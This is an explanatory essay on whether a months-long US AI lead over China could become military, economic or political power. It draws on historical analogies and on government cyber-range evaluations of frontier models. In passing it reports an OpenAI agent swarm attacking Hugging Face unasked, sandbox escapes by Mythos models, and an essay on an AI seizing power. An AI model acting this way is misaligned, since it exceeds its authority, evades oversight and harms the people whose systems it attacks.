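# Converting an AI capability lead into military, economic and political power

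## What an AI capability lead is, and what it takes to turn it into power

An AI capability lead is the time by which one developer's or country's best AI is ahead of a rival's. Analysts usually state it in months. If the best Chinese model in December can do what the best American model could do in April, the American lead is eight months. Companies and governments in both countries compete for a lead, partly because many people in them expect whoever is ahead in AI to also gain an advantage in weapons, wealth and influence.

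A better AI model is software in a data center. Its owner gains military, economic or political power only after using it to make something that gives another state a reason to yield, and that is often something physical that takes a long time to build. How much a lead is worth depends on how long that work takes and on what the rival does in the meantime.

### How large the lead is

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI compared the two countries' most capable publicly released models on benchmarks (standard tests) and combined the scores into one measure of capability over time. A Mozilla report puts the gap at four months for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.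 Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them.

Estimates of the lead vary a good deal. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by the testing site Arena. Opus 4.8 had been the flagship of the American company Anthropic until June. But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Four to nine months is a fair working range, but it covers only released models, not those that laboratories keep to themselves.

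China also stays close to the United States partly by relying on American work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish between capability that China develops with its own chips, talent and data and capability that it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A rival that is six months behind because it copies the leader might not overtake if the leader stopped.

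A lead measured in months is also a poor measure of how much AI each country can run. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead in research at a few months but the American advantage in compute, the chips that train and run AI, at about nine to one. With equally good models, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers. The effect on research speed would be smaller, because research does not split neatly into parallel tasks. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives a narrower compute gap for May 2025, when the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent.

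### From a model to a political result

The debate is mostly about two kinds of future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers differ on how capable AI must be to count as AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, requires AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

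The most anyone claims such systems could provide is a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term, used it to mean technological and other advantages big enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". A state could win a war with a better air force, or earn a fortune from AI services, and still fall far short of that.

A swarm of attack drones illustrates the steps from AI capability to power. The leader's AI must first be able to do the relevant engineering. Engineers, human or artificial, then have to turn that ability into a design that works outside a simulation. Factories have to produce the drones in quantity, which takes motors, minerals, electricity and machine tools. Armed forces have to deploy them, which takes trained units, maintenance and a way of getting the drones to where they are needed. The government must then use the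 swarm or threaten to use it. Finally, the other side has to respond by withdrawing, signing an agreement, disarming or accepting a new government. If any step fails, the earlier ones have no political effect.

CNAS likewise argues that having AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do those tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The think tank adds that the conversion might sometimes not work at all.

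The conversion lag is the time between gaining an AI capability and having a usable instrument of power made with it. In the drone example, it covers design, production and deployment. The lag can be short for software but can last years for an instrument that needs new factories.

### A formula for the leader's window

A simple formula illustrates how the lead and the lag interact. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to data.

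Start the clock in the month when the leader gets the AI. The leader fields its instrument after C months. The rival gets the same AI at month L, so L is the capability lead, and needs C′ months to field an instrument of its own. The rival may also notice what is happening at month D and build a countermeasure by other means in R months. Those means need not involve advanced AI: a state can harden networks, disperse its forces or buy more of a weapon it already has. The leader's window, the time during which it has something the rival cannot answer, is

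W = min(L + C′, D + R) − C

Suppose the lead is six months, both sides need 36 months to field the instrument, and the rival notices after a year and needs 18 months for its countermeasure. The leader fields its instrument at month 36, and the rival would field its own at month 42, but the rival's countermeasure is ready at month 30. The window is 30 − 36, or minus six months, because the countermeasure is ready six months before the leader's instrument.

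| Case | L | C | C′ | D | R | Window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6 | 36 | 36 | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| No countermeasure exists | 6 | 36 | 36 | – | – | +6 |
| Leader hides the program until month 30 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 30 | 18 | +6 |
| Both sides can field in three months | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| Rival builds faster, no countermeasure | 6 | 36 | 24 | – | – | −6 |
| Rival steals the AI after one month, no countermeasure | 1 | 36 | 36 | – | – | +1 |

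The table shows that a lead of a few months can matter even if weapons take years to build. When both sides face the same lag, the leader still fields its instrument six months before the rival fields a copy. But a long lag hurts the leader by giving the rival time to respond. With D at 12 months, the leader in the worked example has no window unless the countermeasure takes more than 24 months, and it gets the full six months only if the countermeasure takes 30 or more.

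The formula treats every countermeasure as complete, though most are partial. It also leaves out whether six months is long enough to achieve anything with the instrument. And it counts every month of lead as equal, although a month of very fast AI progress may open a much wider gap than an ordinary one. Much of the disagreement over short leads comes from this last simplification.

### Whether months could be decisive

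*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the most ambitious view the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI takes over AI research, the leader's progress accelerates, and even a small initial gap widens until nobody can close it. The leader then uses the same AI to invent and operate weapons, and can eventually neutralize its opponents' defenses cheaply. Proponents assume that the leader stays in control of its superintelligence. People who expect humanity to lose that control hold what the paper calls the extinction doctrine. Under the replacement doctrine, AI automates much work but gives nobody a weapon that beats all others.

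Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential statement of the dominance view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks in the 100-hour ground war, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects that an attacker with superintelligence could even destroy nuclear deterrents before they could be used.

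His claim about a lead of *months* is more conditional. He finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that only a few months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might be enough even before they are widely deployed, for example if they could shut down older militaries by hacking them.

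The Gulf War comparison supports this argument less than it appears to. The coalition already had its guided munitions and better tank sights in the field when the fighting began, so the war is evidence of what a large gap between two arsenals does, but not of how a gap between two AI models becomes a gap between arsenals. Aschenbrenner argues that AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade and that hacking needs almost no production. In the formula's terms, he expects C to be small. He allows for "many frictions that could slow things down", and he also warned that unless American laboratories tightened their security, China could steal the key algorithms, which would shrink L.

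Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organization, told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that AGI might give a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a decisive weapon. He puts this problem first on his list and calls it "wonder weapons". His example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disables the victim's ability to strike back by cyber means. He treats such a breakthrough as something to plan for, but doesn't predict it or give it a probability. His example is narrower than Aschenbrenner's scenario, since a country that can no longer retaliate by cyber means may still have its missiles.

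Mitre's next problem is "systemic shifts". Here he draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation, which suggests that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. If this holds for AGI, the difference between C and C′ will often matter more than L.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead is enough for a decisive advantage. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels and suggest that the leader may need to be far ahead, say at level 30 when its rival is at level 15. Very advanced AI could overwhelm a country that has today's models and still fail against a country with nearly the same AI. People who favor racing seem to assume instead that there is some level that gives whoever reaches it a decisive advantage over everyone below, including a rival one level behind.

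They also think wide gaps will be hard to get. A follower can distill or steal the leader's models. They rate AI companies' security at two to three on a common five-level scale, well below what it would take to stop a capable state. A government that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. But they concede that AI might find ever more efficient ways to train its successors, which could produce substantial leads, and they consider the question open.

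This is their real disagreement with Aschenbrenner, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The dominance doctrine starts from this process. Yet estimates of the American lead were still under a year in November, about the same as in April. Faster progress at the frontier had not yet produced a publicly visible gap that followers could not close.

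### The CNAS framework

CNAS published its framework in August 2026 and describes the method as "informed speculation": assume that AGI is imminent or already exists, and ask how the United States and China might gain or lose power. It proposes five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
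- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Misalignment, where an AI acts against its operators' intentions, belongs on the list because it could leave a country weaker even if that country reaches AGI first.

The framework also divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The capability lead in AGI is the length of the third phase. In the worked example, the leader's monopoly on AGI ends at month 6, but its new weapon arrives at month 36, when both states have had AGI for two and a half years. Only instruments with a conversion lag under six months would be ready while the monopoly lasted.

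CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if the arrival of AGI is neither a discrete event nor observable. A rival could then notice late, or be alarmed by a breakthrough that had not happened. CNAS's recommendations to Washington include holding an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. These recommendations suggest that CNAS expects the side that is behind to respond. It also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

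### Amodei's proposal to spend the lead on safety

A leader can also use its lead to slow down. Amodei proposed this in September 2026 because AI was accelerating AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. His plan is first to place outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, then to have companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and finally to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

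Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would put China in a position to dominate them militarily, "for example with AI-driven drones". He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. A lead of four to nine months is shorter than that, so the rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with Beijing or from a wider lead. Amodei seeks both, and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down anyway, since its compute advantage would let it match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips.

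In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's passage on China "an incomplete link chain". He asks what the lead would be in, since one country may have the best model and the other the most robots. He also asks how a better frontier model would lead to military domination, which would still require sourcing minerals, building factories, training engineers and moving drones into a theater of war. This complaint about missing steps is much stronger than his charge that Amodei forgets, in discussing China, that advanced AI may escape its owners' control. That charge is unfair, because the passage he quotes begins with the alignment risks that Chinese projects would run. If the United States spent its whole lead on safety, L would be zero, and the race to field a given weapon would depend on C′ − C,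 or who builds faster. Aschenbrenner, who was not optimistic about China, thought building was the one thing China could do better. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday. By Monday, China's commerce ministry had called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

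## What earlier technology leads did and did not win

The Cold War began with one of the clearest technology leads on record. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. That 49-month nuclear monopoly lasted five to twelve times as long as the current American lead over China in AI, which is four to nine months. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest historical analogy to the arrival of advanced AI.

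### The American nuclear monopoly

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for the same years.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
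| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two counts differ by more than a factor of two for 1947 and 1948, but in both, more than half of the 1949 arsenal was less than a year old. Both also overstate how many bombs were ready to use in the early years. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs, and none had been fully assembled.

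The first aircraft used to deliver atomic bombs was the B-29, a propeller-driven bomber that carried one bomb, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). It could not fly from American soil to most Soviet cities and back, so an attack depended on bases abroad.

American planners did not think this force could win a war by itself. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. (By the official count, the United States had fewer than seventy bombs the year before.) The Joint Chiefs built this conclusion into Offtackle, the emergency war plan they approved that December. They expected Soviet armies to attack in Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and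 did not expect bombing to stop them. The Western Allies would be too weak to hold the continent, so they would try to keep Britain and North Africa and later fight their way back into Europe, as they had in 1944. The surviving evidence is fragmentary, but Soviet planners seem to have pictured the war in much the same way.

The Soviet Union had a partial countermeasure before the bomb existed. Stalin could not hit American cities, but his army could probably take Western Europe. In the formula for the leader's window, D + R was close to zero.

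Some Americans still wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. Gentile describes preventive war against the Soviet Union as a widespread idea in these years, though leaders were often cryptic in advocating it because it meant striking first. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called openly for a war for peace in August 1950, the government disowned his speech. By then the Soviet Union also had the bomb. NSC 68, a policy paper that Truman's officials had finished that April, rejected preventive war on the grounds that most Americans would find it unacceptable and that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Kremlin give in.

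Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb, and spies inside the Manhattan Project helped it. The first Soviet test came 20 months after Moscow's target date but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

The monopoly did have political effects, all of which helped Washington hold what it already had. Holloway credits the bomb with giving Americans the confidence to make security commitments, above all to Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. He also thinks it made Stalin more cautious. During the Berlin crisis, Truman sent B-29s to Europe in July 1948 to signal that the United States would defend the region with nuclear weapons if necessary, although these aircraft could not carry them.

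The American lead in atomic weapons did much less to win concessions from Moscow. At the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped to find the Soviets more pliable. Stalin instead became more stubborn, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness", because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite further pressure. The Berlin blockade went on for ten months after the B-29s arrived. In 1946 the Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one explanation, that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China's commerce ministry reacted similarly to Amodei's proposal to slow AI down.

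Truman arguably did little to exploit the nuclear monopoly. He never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, so nobody knows what an ultimatum would have achieved, especially in 1949, when the arsenal was finally growing fast. A more ruthless government might have got more, but it would have been threatening a war that its own planners expected to be long and to involve losing Western Europe, at least for a time. The monopoly is good evidence that possessing such a weapon does not by itself bring concessions, but weaker evidence about what a leader willing to use one could extract.

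The United States stayed well ahead in number of nuclear weapons after 1949 and kept gaining new technical leads. It tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable design. Norris lists more such advances, including smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. The Soviets eventually matched them all, and in his view American superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of".

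### Dreadnought and the Gulf War

HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, was faster and had more heavy guns than any other battleship. Germany commissioned its first ship of the type, the Nassau, in October 1909. Britain's lead lasted just under three years, and for much of that time it had only a handful of the new ships. The lead won no concession from Germany. The new design also made every older battleship obsolete, and because Britain owned more of those than anyone else, Germany could now compete from a more even start. Britain stayed ahead until war came in 1914, but it did so by outbuilding Germany at great expense.

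The United States has the world's strongest conventional forces, so it could run into the same problem with AI. If AI-directed drones make aircraft carriers and crewed jets less useful, the American arsenal would lose more value than the Chinese one.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had a long technology lead and had deployed the technology widely. Its stealth aircraft and satellite-aided precision weapons came out of the Second Offset, a strategy of using technology to counter the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls the resulting lead one of the most sustainable first-mover advantages in modern military history, since other countries took decades to master the same abilities. The United States began the work in the 1970s, so it had well over a decade to turn the technology into trained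 units. It then had more than five months to move over half a million troops to the Gulf while Iraq left them largely undisturbed.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had the limited aim of forcing Iraq out of Kuwait, and it achieved this in six weeks. Saddam Hussein remained in power for another twelve years. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. It is much harder to say what a similar advantage would achieve against China, which has a nuclear arsenal and would respond during the buildup.

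### The conquistadors

The best historical case for quick domination by a small force is much older. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is about an AI system seizing power, but its argument also applies to a state with an AI lead. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

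Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. He attributes the rest of their success to strategic and diplomatic cunning gained from experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, while the Incas had no such precedent to study. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over, and that a moderate advantage in weapons and cunning might be enough.

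Readers replied that Old World diseases explained much of the Spanish success. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final siege, and a plague and a civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books. The order of events gives him some support, since Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage before the epidemic. But the Aztecs then drove the Spaniards out of the city, inflicting heavy losses, and were defeated only after smallpox had struck, so it is hard to be confident that Cortés would have won without it.

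Local allies mattered at least as much. Fewer than 1 percent of the attackers at Tenochtitlan were Spaniards, the historian Matthew Restall notes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Most were Nahuas, including many Aztec subjects. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the empire for decades, supplied food, a refuge and tens of thousands of warriors. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without such help. He explains that Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the cities they defeated and otherwise left them alone, so the allies helped without expecting the direct rule that Spain later imposed.

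Kokotajlo already gives diplomacy a large role, so the allies do not refute him, but they do change what the case is a precedent for. The army that took Tenochtitlan was an enormous coalition in which the Spaniards were a small contingent, about a thousand at the end of the siege. The coalition formed partly because its members misjudged what the Spaniards would do afterwards. A state trying the same thing with AI would need partners who make a similar mistake. Taking the capital also did not bring control of the country. Restall counts another 26 years of military campaigns in and around the former empire.

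Disease does not confound Albuquerque's case, and his opponents also had gunpowder. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he too relied on local allies. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman (2018) attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and especially to the Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states, and he considers military innovations insignificant. That seems too strong a claim about war at sea, where Portugal's fast, heavily armed ships gave it a real advantage, but it fits the modest territory Portugal gained on land.

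The lead was also far longer than the lead in AI today. People in Eurasia had worked iron for more than two thousand years before Cortés sailed, and the Aztecs had two years to respond to steel, horses and cannons.

### Why some leads last

Germany needed less than three years to match the Dreadnought. The first American stealth aircraft, the F-117, became operational in 1983, and China did not have a stealth fighter in service until 2017. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) attributes such differences to the growing complexity of weapons and rejects the common assumption that latecomers catch up cheaply by copying. Every part of a modern fighter has to work almost perfectly. In a single-engine jet, for example, even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable, according to Gilli and Gilli's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019).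 Much of the knowledge needed to reach this standard is tacit, meaning that engineers learned it from experience and never wrote it down. Such knowledge can hardly be stolen, as former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors argue in a passage that Gilli and Gilli quote in War on the Rocks.

Robert Farley, replying in The Diplomat (2019), pointed out that governments would hardly need export controls if complexity were enough to stop imitation. He thinks these controls and intellectual property law explain part of China's difficulty in imitating.

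Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a rival could steal the leader's model and still spend years failing to build the weapons designed with it. In the formula's terms, C′ would be much longer than C. But the model is a file that a thief can copy exactly, and an AI that can do the work of weapons engineers would bring some of their know-how with it. Gilli and Gilli's evidence comes from a time when know-how could not be stolen this way. Even so, the thief would lack test ranges, suppliers and experienced factories.

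In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz sets out a theory of adoption capacity. He argues that whether armed forces can use an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they must reorganize to use it. Expensive innovations that fit existing forces favor countries that are already strong. Innovations that require a new kind of organization give newcomers a chance, because successful forces have more to unlearn. CNAS's 2018 report, which Horowitz co-wrote, uses the aircraft carrier as an example. Britain invented it, but the Royal Navy was so good at battleship warfare that it saw carriers mainly as a way to spot targets for battleships. The United States and Japan realized that they could use carriers as floating airfields.

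Frontier AI is very expensive to train but much cheaper to run. A follower with a copied or open-weight model can skip most of the training cost, and organizational change then becomes the main obstacle for both leader and follower. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that a lead of a few months is worth little to a military that takes years to change how it buys equipment and trains its officers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process". He compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Unlike aircraft carriers, AI could do some of the assimilating itself, for instance by rewriting plans and training staff, but commanders would still have to be willing to give it authority.

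In his Oxford thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, widely through their economies. He rejects the standard view that they rise by dominating innovation in new industries and collecting monopoly profits. Spreading a technology this way usually takes decades, and it depends on having many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. If he is right, a lead of several months at the frontier should hardly matter. Ding still favors America's chances, because he thinks it spreads technology better than China does. Pruet and colleagues similarly think that general-purpose advances have often shifted military power more than particular weapons have. Inventors developed the marine chronometer for commercial navigation, for example, and it let European navies reach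 countries that had been safe from them.

AI may spread faster than Ding's theory predicts. By early 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared, about one person in ten was using large AI models. But Pruet and colleagues suspect that people are still using AI the way the first electrified factories used electricity, which directly replaced the old power source in buildings laid out for steam. Ding's theory also explains which economies rise over decades, so it offers little guidance about a sudden military breakthrough.

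All three theories rest on technologies, such as the Dreadnought and the atomic bomb, that people had to improve without help from the technology itself. None of these cases involved anything like the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects, so they cannot rule out a decisive lead from one. But the delays that limited the American atomic monopoly were mostly in making bombs, preparing aircraft and countering the Soviet army, and faster research would have shortened only some of them.

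## Cyber operations

A state can attack another state's computers without a bomb plant, bombers or overseas bases, because the weapon is software and the AI that writes it runs in data centers the attacker already has. The time the leader needs to field its instrument, which is C in the formula for the leader's window, could therefore fall from years to weeks. This is why people who expect a short AI lead to matter usually expect it to matter first in cyber operations.

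How short C is depends on the target. An AI may break into a poorly maintained company network in hours. Disabling a rival's air defenses on the morning of a war takes much more preparation, some of it away from a computer.

### What an attack requires

An attacker has to find a flaw in the target's software, get into the target's network, stay there unnoticed, and cause the intended effect at the intended time.

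In cyber operations, AI speeds up the search for software flaws the most. Attackers can often study a copy of the software on their own machines, and they can tell at once whether an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, works. Human experts in this work are scarce. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites 2017 research in which experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit, and lost touch with the field after about three years.

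AI helps an attacker break into a network that is connected to the internet or whose employees can be fooled by a well-written message. To enter a closed military network, the attacker may still need an agent on site or a compromised supplier. Once the attacker is inside, AI can extend that access very quickly. Keeping it for months depends partly on luck, since a routine update or a replaced server can shut the attacker out even if nobody has noticed the intrusion.

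AI probably helps least with timing the effect. The attacker has to know how equipment it has never touched will behave, and how soon the operators will work around the damage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, gives this difficulty as one of three reasons why states have almost always used cyber weapons tactically. The others are complex secrecy rules and a shortage of experts. He considers the shortage the most important reason, and expects AI to relieve it enough to make cyber operations much more useful strategically.

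### What tests have measured

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are the AI models best known for finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and reported that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another gain in November. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted people and organizations.

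The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the Mythos models and their competitors since the spring. Some of its tests are short puzzles that each require one skill. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, so these tests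 could no longer measure how capable they were.

AISI's cyber ranges are closer to real operations. A range is a simulated network that the model has to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, though it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But The Last Ones is an easy target, because AISI built a route into the network and let the models start inside it. Nobody defended the network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

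In December, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. The models had to form hypotheses about the network, test them and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

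| Range | Model | Full solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 3 of 10 |
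| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

The Zero Energy range is small and has no real users. Its protection software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a network misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can take over a fairly well-secured network once it has a way in, but much weaker evidence that it could get into a military network. They don't show whether it could stay hidden there for a year or switch something off at an agreed time.

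### How quickly followers catch up

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, which let anyone download the model. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two about equally good on three new cyber ranges. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports three solves of Doing Life by Kimi and two by Mythos 5, too few to show that either model is better. A Chinese company thus matched the American model about four months after its release.

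This fits AISI's earlier measurements. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since then. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could solve Zero Energy, so OpenAI's best models were still clearly ahead.

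Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security-related material from its training data. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained on the full data and 33.3 percent for the older Kimi K3. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Moonshot did not set out to teach its model to hack. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company says the ability grew out of security material scattered through its general training data and tasks. If that is right, a follower that catches up in coding will also get much of the leader's hacking ability.

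The gap may be larger on the hardest work than it is on average. In July, AISI and CAISI asked models to write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, likewise found that closed models were more reliable over long operations. Reliability matters a lot to a government planning a single coordinated attack. The United States would also still have more compute after losing its lead in models, so it could work on far more targets at once.

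### Could a cyberattack disarm a rival?

The argument that an AI lead could let a state disable a rival through cyber operations rests on scale. Until now, states have had only enough experts for a few difficult operations at a time. With thousands of AI operators, a state could prepare access to a rival's air defenses, communications, logistics and power grid, then disable them all within the same hour, before the defenders could learn from the first failure. Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would be a narrower version of this attack.

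AI already runs some cyber operations. In 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. A spy who can read a network's files can often damage the network too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and so has an interest in alarming it.

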